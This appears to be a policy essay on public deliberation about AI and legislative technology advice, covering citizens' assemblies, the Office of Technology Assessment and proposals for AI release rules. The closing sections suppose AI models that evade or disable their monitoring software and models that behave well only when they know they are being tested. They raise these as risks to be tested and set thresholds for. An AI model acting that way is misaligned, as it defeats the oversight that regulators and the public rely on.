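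Participants changed their answers significantly on 66 of the 72 questions. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about four such changes. News coverage could also have changed people's answers, so the study compared participants with a control group. On 22 of the 27 questions that divided the parties most sharply, participants changed significantly compared with the control group, whose average position on them hardly moved.

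Almost all the changes were towards doing more about climate change. On many proposals, Republican support rose from around 35% to 55% or more. Democrats had less room to increase their support on these questions, but they became more willing to include new nuclear plants in the energy supply. Most Republicans remained wary of a fixed 2050 deadline for phasing out oil and natural gas.

The gap between the parties therefore narrowed mainly because one side moved. Fishkin's team calls this depolarisation, defined as the parties' average positions moving closer together, but a critic could call it persuasion. The team's best answer is that people moved for identifiable reasons. Participants came to agree more with four factual statements about climate change, and those whose beliefs changed most also tended to change their policy views most. *Beyond Polarization* (2026), a computational analysis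 of deliberation, similarly links changes of opinion to people selectively adopting well-reasoned arguments. Republican resistance to the 2050 deadline also suggests that participants weren't just agreeing with whatever they heard.

One weakness is that the participants had agreed to spend hours in discussion, whereas the controls had agreed only to fill in questionnaires. Weighting can match the two groups on age, education and party, but people willing to give up that much time may be more open to changing their minds, so deliberation might change the general public's views less.

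It is also easier to brief people on climate than on AI. Scientists agree that the planet is warming and why, so a briefing can correct mistaken beliefs. Informed people still disagree about whether AI will soon automate its own development, so a briefing that presented the question as settled would mislead readers.

### Did it change votes a year later?

Shortly before the November 2022 congressional elections, the researchers asked both groups how important climate was to their vote and which party they wanted to control Congress. Taking part had no strong effect of its own on party preference, but it strengthened the link between the two answers. Among people who called climate most important, participants were 10% more likely than controls to want a Democratic Congress, and among those who considered it unimportant, participants were 23% less likely. In the control group, the importance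 people gave to climate made hardly any difference to party preference. When the researchers repeated the analysis for crime and the state of democracy, which the groups had not discussed, they found no comparable effect.

Fishkin's team concludes that deliberation can produce "deliberative voters", who vote according to policies they have thought about. Achen and Bartels regard such voters as part of the folk theory of democracy. To explain how a weekend could matter after a year, the team proposes that deliberation awakens a lasting civic engagement, which then influences the vote. It tests this with mediation analysis, which divides an effect into a direct and an indirect part:

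total effect = c′ + a × b

Here a is the effect of deliberation on an intermediate step, such as worry about the climate, and b is the effect of that step on the outcome. The direct effect, c′, is the rest of deliberation's effect on the outcome. If deliberation raised worry by half a point, and each point of worry raised the importance of climate to someone's vote by 0.6 points, the indirect effect would be 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 points. The team measured worry, belief and knowledge in two ways each. Five of the six measures showed an indirect effect on how important climate was to people's votes, but only three showed an indirect effect on whether people wanted a Democratic Congress.

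The control group makes the estimate of a, the event's effect on worry, fairly trustworthy. The estimate of b, the effect of worry on climate engagement, is much less trustworthy because the study did not assign worry at random. A participant who joined an environmental group after the event might have become both more worried and more inclined to vote on climate, without the worry causing the vote. The three scales also measure engagement with climate change, which is narrower than civic engagement.

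Another possible explanation for the link between climate and party preference is that deliberation changed who called climate important, not how they planned to vote, since people stated both in the same survey. Suppose half of participants and half of controls want a Democratic Congress, and half of the people on each side call climate important. Deliberation then leads 10 in every 100 participants, all of them Democratic supporters, to start calling climate important, but changes nobody's vote. Democratic support is now 58% among participants who call climate important (35 of 60) and 38% among the rest (15 of 40), compared with 50% among controls, whether or not they call climate important. The researchers found this same pattern. They adjusted for party and earlier climate views, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't exclude it.

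The experiment is therefore strong evidence that information and argument can change policy opinions, and reasonable evidence that an issue can stay salient for a year. It is weak evidence that deliberation changed votes, which the researchers did not observe. The same team had reported a similar indirect effect from an in-person event before the 2020 presidential election, but that analysis makes the same assumption about b.

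### The people who weren't in the room

When deliberation changes participants' minds, they stop resembling the public they were meant to represent. The philosopher Cristina Lafont bases her main objection on this. If a panel's conclusions carry authority, everyone else has to defer to fellow citizens whom they didn't choose and whose discussions they didn't hear. *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy* (Petit and Oleart, 2026) quotes her view that "empowering the few is hardly ever a way of empowering the many." Fewer than one in 250,000 American adults took part in America in One Room.

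Fishkin first replies that the panel shows what the public would think under good conditions. That is useful to know, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to obey the panel. Lafont's objection is therefore much stronger against panels that make binding decisions than against those that advise, as the Cambridge board did on gene-splicing research before elected councillors voted. An advisory panel can also publish its reasons, so that outsiders can examine them and disagree.

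His more ambitious reply is to let many more people deliberate. Human moderators are expensive, but software could in principle moderate any number of small groups at once, and participants rated it at least as highly as human moderators. Expanding deliberation doesn't solve the problem of rational ignorance, however, and the people who found several hours to take part would be unusually interested in the subject.

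### Stanford's AI panels

In October 2025, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a deliberative poll on proposals from Colorado's 2024 law on algorithms that help decide who gets a job, a home or medical treatment. According to the lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, 202 people from across the country and 52 from Colorado took part, with control groups of 273 and 67. The topics included consumers' rights and the legal responsibilities of companies that build or use such systems. Legislators had already postponed the law's start from February to June 2026, as Government Technology reported, and have since replaced the law.

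The lab's overview describes this design but reports no changes of opinion. With samples of this size, chance could produce a gap between participants and controls of about 9 percentage points in the national groups and about 18 in the Colorado groups, even if both gave the same answers on average. Comparing each person's answers before and after deliberating would narrow those ranges, but the Colorado panel could reliably show only large shifts.

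A month later, 503 people in the United States and India deliberated about AI agents, systems that plan and act on a user's behalf. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* calls the event the first Industry-Wide Forum because Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft collaborated on it. Participants favoured agents for repetitive or low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. During deliberation, they said they were open to riskier uses if the agent protected their privacy and got their approval before acting.

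Other preferences were steadier. Participants consistently wanted to know when they were dealing with an AI agent, according to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026). In both countries, they also wanted agents to adapt to their culture by asking about it rather than guessing from their location or language. Neither summary gives before-and-after figures or describes a control group, so the size of any shift is unclear. Requiring the user's approval is still sensible, because it lets the user stop a mistaken payment before it goes through.

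Companies that sell AI agents have an interest in how the public sees the technology. Academics and non-profit groups, including the Center for Democracy and Technology, checked the forum's briefings for balance, and some answered participants' questions, which makes crude bias in the materials less likely. The sponsors' influence is easier to see in the choice of subject. According to Meta, the guiding questions were how people should use AI agents and where users see the most value in them. Someone who thinks companies shouldn't build such agents yet has little to contribute to either question.

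Sponsors also decide what happens to the results. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore describes how Anthropic and a non-profit partner collected principles for an AI model from about 1,000 Americans in 2023. A model trained on them was less biased in some areas than the standard one. But in January 2026, Anthropic published new principles for Claude that a small internal team had written with advice from a few outsiders. Landemore advised OpenAI's 2023 programme, which funded ten teams to test ways of consulting the public. She says it never led to anything close to what the company could have done.

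### Forty people in Lausanne

An assembly held in French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025 had no backing from a technology company and gave its members more freedom to choose their subjects. The AI centre at EPFL, the federal technical university in Lausanne, organised it with the University of Geneva. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the organisers wrote to 7,000 people whose addresses the Federal Statistical Office had drawn at random. Of these, 734 answered a questionnaire and 177, about 2.5% of those invited, were willing and able to attend for four days. A weighted lottery then picked 40, correcting some of the imbalance among the volunteers. University graduates, for example, made up 49% of the volunteers and 37.5% of the assembly.

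On the first of two weekends, members heard from experts and two members of parliament and identified eight clusters of issues. On the second, they cut these to five, wrote proposals for each and voted on the final wording. The organisers count 20 proposals, although their list numbers only 19. Among other things, the assembly wanted:

- a federal office for AI and new technologies
- a tax or levy on AI providers that cause lasting job losses
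- a label for work made by humans
- an independent body to audit whether AI tools follow ethical rules

After the four days, members reported a significantly more favourable view of AI on average, in the statistical sense. They still wanted regulation and rejected the prospect of AI in every part of life. People can like a technology more after learning about it and also want firmer rules. But without a control group, the organisers can't separate the effect of the discussions from that of spending two pleasant weekends at an AI centre.

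Members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, but it is hard for people who are new to a subject to judge a briefing, because they can't notice which arguments were left out. The main expert on both days of the first weekend was Marcel Salathé of EPFL's own AI centre, and the final proposals include lasting funds for AI research, with EPFL as an example. Members may well have supported this funding on its merits, since 57% of the people who answered the earlier questionnaire trusted universities to develop AI responsibly and only 10% trusted technology companies. Even so, an organiser that might receive the money should let someone else choose the experts.

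In the questionnaire, 63% were very or extremely concerned that AI could become too powerful or uncontrollable, more than were worried about job losses, yet none of the assembly's proposals dealt with this directly. The closest members came was in the preamble, where they call AI a "good servant, bad master" and ask for limits on how far AI systems can make decisions on their own. Forty people can't pursue every worry in four days, and the questionnaire presented this one in a list, which tends to raise the numbers. But members wrote specific proposals on copyright and local festivals, while the limit on AI's autonomy remained a general request.

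### "Citizenwashing" in Brussels

Petit and Oleart criticize government-run panels more harshly. They attended every session of two panels on EU technology policy and concluded that officials used the panels to build support for their existing policies. They call this citizenwashing, creating the appearance of public involvement when the public's views have no real chance of changing the outcome.

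Their clearer case is a panel of 150 Europeans that the European Commission convened in 2023 to discuss virtual worlds, the immersive online environments sometimes called the metaverse. The Commission asked what should guide the development of "desirable and fair virtual worlds", which left out whether Europe should invest in them at all. A manager from the carmaker Renault appeared as an expert, and the organisers played a promotional video about the company's "industrial metaverse" without offering a critical view. Experts answered participants' early questions alongside a comedy troupe, and in the final working session someone still asked what the metaverse was. Of the panel's 23 recommendations, one mentioned penalties for companies and one binding legislation.

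The second panel brought 60 Belgians together for three weekends in early 2024 to discuss AI. The Belgian government asked for their views on AI's future development in Europe, its risks and opportunities, and what European politicians and companies should focus on. Most experts described AI's potential favourably, apart from warnings about deepfakes, and organisers stressed that Europe was falling behind the United States and China. The panel produced nine broad messages. EU institutions had agreed on their main AI law in December 2023, so the panel came too late to influence it.

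Petit and Oleart accept that a panel may agree with official policy for good reasons. Their observations show that the framing was narrow, but not what the same people would have recommended under a wider one. Researchers could test that by splitting a panel at random, briefing each half with material from a different organisation, and comparing the recommendations. If the two halves largely agreed, the charge of citizenwashing would be much weaker. A simpler precaution is to let critics of a policy write part of the briefing and let participants reject the question they are given.

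### The question nobody has asked

There appears to have been no deliberative poll or citizens' assembly about loss of control, superintelligence or a pause in AI development. The main panels came no closer than this:

| Panel | Participants | Subject | Closest approach to loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgian government, 2024 | 60 | AI's future in Europe | A general question about risks |
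| Stanford, October 2025 | 254 | Algorithms in jobs, housing and healthcare | Legal duties for developers |
| Industry-Wide Forum, November 2025 | 503 | AI agents | Users' approval of an agent's actions |
| EPFL, November 2025 | 40 | AI in Swiss society | A call to limit autonomous decisions |

Other events had less to do with transformative AI. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports on a forum about chatbots with 1,545 participants and 1,108 controls in four countries. *AI Wearables*, from the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, describes how 550 Americans and Indians discussed privacy and wearable AI devices. The lab's list, *Artificial Intelligence Deliberative Experiments*, also includes a Taiwanese poll on using AI to make information more trustworthy.

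Opinions from these panels don't transfer easily to catastrophic risk. Participants in the Industry-Wide Forum would trust an agent with more if it had to wait for their approval, but in a loss of control the system would no longer wait. The majorities for caution found in polls have therefore not yet been tested by deliberation, the method best suited to testing them.

Several campaigners want citizens to deliberate on AI at the international level. In *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, Patel and Wilson (2025) described a global assembly that was then being set up, with climate as its first subject. Citizens' Track on AI, a 2026 campaign, seeks a permanent place for such assemblies in international AI governance.

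### What an assembly on dangerous AI could decide

*What an AI Citizens Assembly Should and Should Not Decide*, a 2026 essay, proposes dividing the work between assemblies, specialists and officials. Assemblies would decide what society values and how much risk it will bear. Specialists would diagnose technical incidents, which are urgent and may involve information that is dangerous to share. A panel of residents could hardly judge, for example, whether a particular model is about to escape its developers' control. Officials would handle emergencies within limits that an assembly had helped to set beforehand, and another assembly could later review whether they had kept to those limits.

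This division also partly answers the complaint that deliberation is too slow. America in One Room took about two months from the first survey to the second, and the Swiss report appeared three months after the assembly. An assessment of a specific AI model could be out of date by then, but a judgement about how long patients should wait for new medicines in return for greater safety would not be, because it doesn't depend on which model is the latest. DemocracyNext's *AI governance* treats some slowness as an advantage, since it gives people time to reach legitimate decisions that take safety into account.

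But values and diagnosis are harder to separate than the essay suggests. An assembly might decide that companies may run no more than a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, but nobody can measure that chance for a system unlike any before it, so specialists would set the policy through their choice of estimate. An assembly could more usefully decide what should happen while the specialists disagree. For example, must a developer show that a model is safe before training a larger one, or must the government first show that it is dangerous? Jurors apply a standard of proof without being detectives, and non-experts can similarly weigh the harm from each kind of mistake.

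Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, would give a global assembly the even larger task of helping to set the speed of AI development. They compare the race between companies and countries to a stag hunt, a game in which everyone does best by cooperating, but players who don't trust the others to cooperate will settle for a smaller, certain reward. If a joint slowdown is worth 4 to each country, racing is worth 3 whatever the other does, and slowing down alone is worth nothing, then a country should slow down only if it is more than 75% sure that its rival will too. Inspections could provide some of that confidence, but Landemore and Tang argue that the rivals also need a witness whom all sides trust, and that evaluators working for the companies can't fill that role.

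The argument depends on the order of those prizes. A government that values winning the race at 5 would keep racing even if it were certain that its rival would slow down, so no assembly could persuade it to stop by reassuring it about its rival. China and the United States would also have to trust the assembly's members and whoever briefed them. An assembly might still help before any such agreement by giving both governments evidence that a slowdown would be popular.

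To deal with the shortage of time, Landemore proposes consulting the public in three stages, the fastest first. Companies would use their chatbots to consult hundreds of millions of people and produce a draft set of principles within months. Live online groups would then revise the draft, and national assemblies, referendums and a global assembly would follow if there was time. She acknowledges that chatbot users don't represent humanity and that the models summarising their answers are biased. The first stage would also be closer to a large opinion survey than to deliberation, because people would answer a machine without hearing from anyone who disagrees with them.

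Most of these proposals leave politicians free to ignore the result. Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, proposes giving a panel some power. A council of 100 randomly selected Americans would spend three months learning about AI and then choose three "constitutions", documents that set out how AI models should behave. Companies could sell models to the federal government only if they had trained them on one of the three. The council would be choosing among values, a task that suits ordinary citizens. But experts from government and industry would write the council's learning materials, so the companies would help educate the people choosing their rules.

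### What officials owe a panel

A government with no duty to respond can praise a panel and adopt only the proposals it likes. President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of France's Citizens' Convention for Climate "without filter", but his government dropped or weakened many of them. In 2021, the convention's members rated the government's response 3.3 out of 10 on average.

California State Assembly's *AB 2103* (2026), a bill by Jacqui Irwin, would give the state's Engaged California programme a basis in law from 1 January 2027, according to the version before the Assembly that spring. The state's Office of Data and Innovation would have to run structured discussions between residents and the government, turn them into practical recommendations and report on its work. The legislature and the secretary of government operations would both help choose the topics.

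Engage California has so far dealt with wildfire recovery and government services, and it publishes its findings and anonymised data so that others can check the analysis, according to Citizen Portal's *Senate committee backs codifying 'Engage California' public deliberation program* (2026), an automated summary of a June hearing. The bill would let the office accept money from partner organisations but would restrict how far those funders could take part.

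The main provisions don't require anyone to adopt a recommendation, and AI is not a required topic. If legislators chose it, they could use the programme to ask Californians about losing control of AI, with public funding and open data, which no company forum has done. A modest addition would require officials to accept or reject each recommendation in writing, with reasons, by a deadline. Elected politicians would still make the decision, as Lafont thinks they should, but the residents who took part could see why officials rejected their advice.

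## The Office of Technology Assessment and what legislators need to know

Unlike a citizens' panel, which meets for a few weekends, a legislature votes on technical questions all year. Its members need advisers who can explain the evidence and don't profit from a particular answer. From 1972 to 1995, the US Congress had its own agency for this, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA).

### An adviser that belonged to Congress

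In the 1960s, Congress was voting on moon rockets, supersonic aircraft and missile defences, and much of its technical advice came from the executive agencies seeking the funding. Kunkle (1995), in *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?*, argues that the desire for independent advice did more to create the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) than concern about technology's side effects. Critics feared the office would be regulation in disguise and called the idea "technology arrestment". The sponsors replied that it would only supply information.

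A board of six senators and six representatives, half from each party, governed OTA. At its peak, OTA cost about $22 million a year and had around 140 full-time employees, according to *Science, Technology, and Democracy* (Graves and Schuman, 2020). Only committee chairs, the board and the director could start a study. Staff from several disciplines gathered existing research and consulted a panel that included people who disagreed with each other. After outside experts reviewed the draft, OTA published a report that set out the options and their drawbacks without recommending one. The average study took 18 months.

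In 1980, Congress was considering whether to make manufacturers put chemical markers in explosives so that police could trace a bomb. The manufacturers said the markers were expensive and wouldn't work. The New Republic's *It's Time to Bring Back Congress's Nerd Squad* describes how OTA found that the markers could help the police but had real safety and cost problems. Congress decided not to require them, as the manufacturers had wanted, but legislators had OTA's findings and didn't have to rely on the manufacturers' claims.

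The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) took years to earn the trust of both parties. By 1977, its first director had resigned, the board's Republican vice chair had quit, and a newspaper columnist was accusing Senator Edward Kennedy of taking it over. The Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026) attributes OTA's recovery to the board's decision to stop hiring staff or choosing advisory panels. In 1984, the Pentagon asked OTA to withdraw a paper on missile defence, and OTA refused.

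### The lie detector study

A polygraph, or lie detector, records breathing, heart rate, blood pressure and sweating while someone answers questions. In 1983, the Reagan administration planned to use polygraphs much more widely on federal employees, to investigate leaks and to screen people with access to secrets. That February, a House committee asked the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to review the evidence on whether polygraphs worked. OTA published its review in November, in half the usual time. It found that polygraphs could detect stress but couldn't reliably show whether lying had caused it.

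Errors matter most when an employer tests many people and few are guilty. Suppose the test gives the right result for three people in four, and an agency tests 1,000 employees, ten of whom have leaked secrets. It will catch seven or eight of the leakers and wrongly accuse about 248 innocent people. Only about 3% of the people it accuses will be guilty. A legislator can follow this calculation without understanding the physiology behind the test.

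Congress temporarily blocked the expansion. In 1988, it banned most private employers from giving job applicants polygraph tests, by 251 votes to 120 in the House and 68 to 24 in the Senate. The Los Angeles Times' *Senate Votes Ban on Polygraph Tests for Job Applicants* reported that Kennedy told the Senate that OTA had found a quarter of examiners' conclusions to be wrong.

OTA's study probably influenced the 1988 law, but it wasn't the only cause. Unions and the American Civil Liberties Union had complained of widespread abuse, and 12 states already had bans. Congress also exempted federal, state and local governments from the law, although the study had begun with a question about federal employees. According to *To Tell the Truth* (Ross 2022), the FBI still tests all its applicants.

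OTA also helped with at least one decision about prevention. Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, originally excluded vaccines. In 1979, OTA published an analysis of the costs and benefits of vaccinating people against pneumococcal pneumonia, and in 1981 Medicare began to pay for the vaccine, the first preventive technology it covered. OTA's *Update of Federal Activities Regarding the Use of Pneumococcal Vaccine* (1984) says that Congress referred to the analysis in its deliberations, though this is the agency's own account of its influence. The update also estimated that only about a quarter of people over 65 had received the vaccine by then.

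### Why Congress closed it

Republicans won the House in 1994 for the first time in 40 years, after promising to cut spending. Their new Speaker, Newt Gingrich, wanted Congress to abolish one of its own agencies first, to justify deeper cuts elsewhere. Graves and Schuman think this symbolism mattered far more than the party's complaints that OTA leaned left and had undermined Reagan's missile defence programme. OTA accounted for less than 1% of the legislative branch's budget, so closing it saved very little.

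Supporters of the closure said that other agencies could do the same work. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* recounts that many people also complained that OTA was slow and that some reports arrived after Congress had already decided. The Federation of American Scientists instead attributes the closure to too few members using the office. This is compatible with Graves and Schuman's finding that OTA received many more requests than it could handle, because the requests came from committee chairs and most members couldn't ask for a study themselves. House Republicans hadn't chaired a committee for 40 years, so many of those who voted to close OTA had never been able to commission a study from it.

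The office's work, like disaster prevention, also offered politicians little reward, because nobody sees the bad laws that good advice prevents. In 2001, six years after Congress voted to close the office, someone mailed anthrax spores to journalists and senators. The office's value then became more obvious, as members of Congress turned to its 1993 report on biological weapons.

### Three decades of trying to replace it

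Congress never repealed the law that created OTA, so it could revive the office by funding it. In 2019, the House approved $6 million, but the final budget included none of it. In May 2025, 34 House Democrats asked for the same amount, according to Capitol Hill Citizen (2025).

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, has taken over some of the OTA's work. It produced 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019. In 2019 it set up a science and technology team, which has since grown from 49 people to more than 100. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, calls the team "better than nothing" in Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*. No law specifically establishes the team, but the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* (2026) proposes one that would make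 it permanent.

On 29 October 2026, the California Democrat Mark Takano introduced the latest bill to revive OTA, with Jay Obernolte among its sponsors. It addresses several of the old complaints. Any member could ask for technical help and get an answer within 14 days, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Seeks to Revive Congressional Technology Office*, and the office would publish how many requests it had completed for each party. But FedScoop's *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway* reports that the bill specifies no funding. The bill will also lapse if Congress doesn't pass it by early January.

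Even the $6 million that supporters have usually requested would pay for a much smaller office than the original OTA, whose last budget would be about $45 million in today's money. Zach Graves thinks a modern equivalent would need closer to $100 million. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google together spent about $48.5 million on lobbying in 2025, though not all of it concerned AI.

### Finland's committee and Wales's commissioner

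In Finland, politicians themselves study the country's long-term future. Parliament set up a Committee for the Future in 1993 and made it permanent in 2000. Its 17 members are all MPs. Once in each parliamentary term, the government sends parliament a report on the country's long-term prospects, and the committee drafts parliament's reply. The committee also studies new technologies, but it doesn't normally handle bills.

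The committee's clearest achievement is this regular exchange, which has made successive governments put their view of the long term in writing. In a 2020 study, the political scientists Vesa Koskimaa and Tapio Raunio found that the committee had strengthened foresight but had little direct influence on legislation. Having no bills to fight over probably helps its members cooperate across parties, but it also makes the committee easy to ignore.

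In Wales, a 2015 law gives a single official, the Future Generations Commissioner, a seven-year term to check whether public bodies take account of the long-term effects of their decisions. The commissioner can review a body's conduct and make recommendations, but can't stop a project or fine anyone. The body must publish a response, and it must follow the recommendations unless it has a good reason not to or chooses another way to meet the same goal.

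The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, publicly opposed a motorway around Newport that would have cost more than £1 billion. In 2019, the first minister, Mark Drakeford, cancelled it, although a planning inspector had recommended approval. He cited cost and environmental damage, so Howe may have influenced the decision but was not solely responsible for it. The same year, a High Court judge refused to let campaigners against a school closure rely on the law, describing its duties as "deliberately vague, general and aspirational".

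OTA had far more technical staff than either of these institutions, but nobody had to respond to its reports. The Welsh duty to respond would be easy to copy. Under such a duty, if an independent adviser warned that a government's AI tests were inadequate, a minister would have to accept the advice or publish a reason for rejecting it.

### What legislators know about AI

*An aging Congress attempts to regulate AI without using it* (Otterbein, Solender and Kight, September 2026) reported that more than two dozen members of Congress and governors said in interviews that they didn't use AI or had hardly tried it. They included the senators who chair the Armed Services and Foreign Relations committees, according to Digi24's *Cine vrea să reglementeze IA în Statele Unite*. Others used it constantly. Representative Don Beyer, who is 76, has studied machine learning at master's level.

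Senate staff also have little access to the systems that Congress is debating. They can use three chatbots but not AI agents, according to NPR's *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off from its most advanced tools* (2026). The Senate's security office doesn't want outside software reading internal files and email. Adam Kovacevich of Chamber of Progress calls such objections a pretext, because large companies with sensitive data use these agents successfully. The security office could protect Senate data and still let staff use an agent by providing one on a separate computer that holds none of that data.

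State legislators in Kansas have no such restrictions. Some use chatbots to summarise bills before a vote or to look for similar laws in other states, according to the Kansas News Service's *Some Kansas lawmakers use AI chatbots in the Statehouse* (2026). Nick Hoheisel, a Republican, said the chatbots had given him false information, especially about court cases, and urged colleagues to check everything two or three times.

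These interviews aren't a random sample, and they measure use more than understanding. A senator who asks a chatbot for recipes every day may know less about how companies test for dangerous abilities than one who has never opened a chatbot but has read the test reports. A short anonymous quiz for legislators would provide better evidence. Questions could cover whether federal law requires a company to test a new model before release, or what a test can show about how the model will behave after release.

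### Understanding it or knowing whom to ask

Critics told Otterbein and colleagues that politicians can't grasp how fast AI is changing unless they use it. The New Republic replies that Congress legislates on war and farming without having fought or farmed. On this view, legislators already hear from plenty of experts, but most have an interest in the outcome, and Congress has too few staff to check their claims.

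Using AI teaches some things quickly. By using a tool that summarises his emails, Senator Tim Kaine learned that the summaries are often wrong. Someone who has watched an agent work for an hour without help will find it easier to imagine what a more capable one might do. But ordinary use reveals little about loss of control, because the worrying behaviour would be rare or would appear only in systems that companies haven't released.

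Relying on advisers also has limits, because a legislator who understands nothing about a subject can't tell whether an adviser is competent or merely confident, or notice when a witness avoids the question. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, Councillor David Clem couldn't judge the biology of gene-splicing, but he noticed that Mark Ptashne hadn't answered him and that scientists were writing their own rules. To notice these things, he needed to understand how evidence and incentives work much more than he needed to know about DNA.

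For AI, a legislator should know roughly what a safety test involves, why passing it doesn't prove a model is safe, and who paid for it. Staff could teach this in a day or two. The legislator would then know enough to use an independent adviser well, but not enough to do without one.

### What the public can see

Even a well-informed legislator or voter can judge only the evidence that companies and governments disclose. In June 2026, President Trump ordered officials to create a voluntary framework that gives the government access to the strongest AI models for up to 30 days before release. The Information reported in November that his administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Without that information, voters can't tell which dangers officials look for or what officials would do if they found one.

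Anthropic justified its redactions in METR's assessment, published the same month, by saying that the missing evidence could help other developers move faster. That is a good reason if faster AI development is dangerous. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and outsiders can't tell how much was withheld for each reason.

Other kinds of secrecy are easier to justify. A detailed account of how a model broke into a computer network could help criminals do the same. Tests also become less useful once their questions are public, because companies can train models on the answers. But these are reasons to withhold methods more than results. Voters would learn a lot from knowing that a model broke into a test network in eight attempts out of ten, and publishing that figure would give attackers little help.

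The government can publish AI test results when it wants to. In 2025, its AI testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), released a comparison of the Chinese model DeepSeek with American models, as MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI* mentions. OTA employed people with security clearances, so it could work with secrets, and it published its reports unless they were classified. A cleared reviewer could likewise read an unredacted AI assessment and tell the public whether its conclusions follow from the evidence. METR did part of this by disclosing how much Anthropic had removed.

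### Five requirements

Legislators first need independent advice, and Congress could provide much of it by passing Takano's bill with enough money to hire technical staff. The 14-day deadline matters because AI changes quickly. If the length of the tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, it grows about 23-fold during an 18-month study. Longer studies would still suit questions that change more slowly, such as who should pay when an AI system causes harm.

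Voters and legislators also need to see test results. Congress could require CAISI to publish a summary of its tests when a company releases a major model. The summary would list what the testers looked for, what they found and what they withheld. Companies that now volunteer their models for testing might stop cooperating if they expected bad publicity, so the law would have to make testing compulsory.

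Governments should also state in advance which results would make them act. Sweden's referendum options set no such condition for closing its reactors, so later governments could keep postponing the closures. An AI law could require the government to delay a model's release if the model evades monitoring software in more than 1% of test attempts. Any such threshold is partly arbitrary, but a company and its critics can both check whether a model has crossed it.

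One named person should decide whether to allow or delay a release. The law could require the commerce secretary, whose department includes CAISI, to sign each decision and defend it before a congressional committee. Voters would then know whom to blame for a mistake. The secretary might become too cautious, since people would notice an accident but not the benefits they lost because of a delay. Each decision should therefore include an estimate of the benefits people would lose from a delay.

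The rules also need review dates, because a threshold that makes sense now may be obsolete within a year. Finland's report on the future comes once every parliamentary term, which is much too slow for AI. Congress could require a public review and a vote every year. Existing rules should stay in force until legislators replace them, so that safeguards don't lapse by accident as Cambridge's gene-splicing rules did.

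### A question for a candidate

A voter at a public meeting could ask a candidate for Congress: "Suppose government testers find that a new AI model can switch off the software that monitors it. Who should decide whether the company may release the model, and what test result should stop the release?"

A good answer would name the decision-maker, give a threshold and acknowledge a drawback. For example, a candidate might say that the commerce secretary should delay any model that evades its monitor in more than 1% of test attempts, until the company fixes the problem and testers repeat the test. The candidate would accept that this could hold back useful products and give foreign companies time to catch up. They would also promise to publish the result and vote on the threshold again within a year.

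Someone who opposes regulation can answer equally well. They might say that the company should decide, because it knows the model best and would have to pay for any damage, and then name a result that would change their mind. "I'll stand up to Big Tech" and "we have to beat China" are poor answers, because voters can't learn from either what would happen to the model.

A legislator questioning an official could also ask how many attempts the testers made. A model that evades its monitor 1% of the time has about a 37% chance of never doing so in 100 attempts, and about a 5% chance in 300. The legislator should then ask whether the model could have recognised that it was being tested, because a model that behaves well only when observed could pass any number of attempts.
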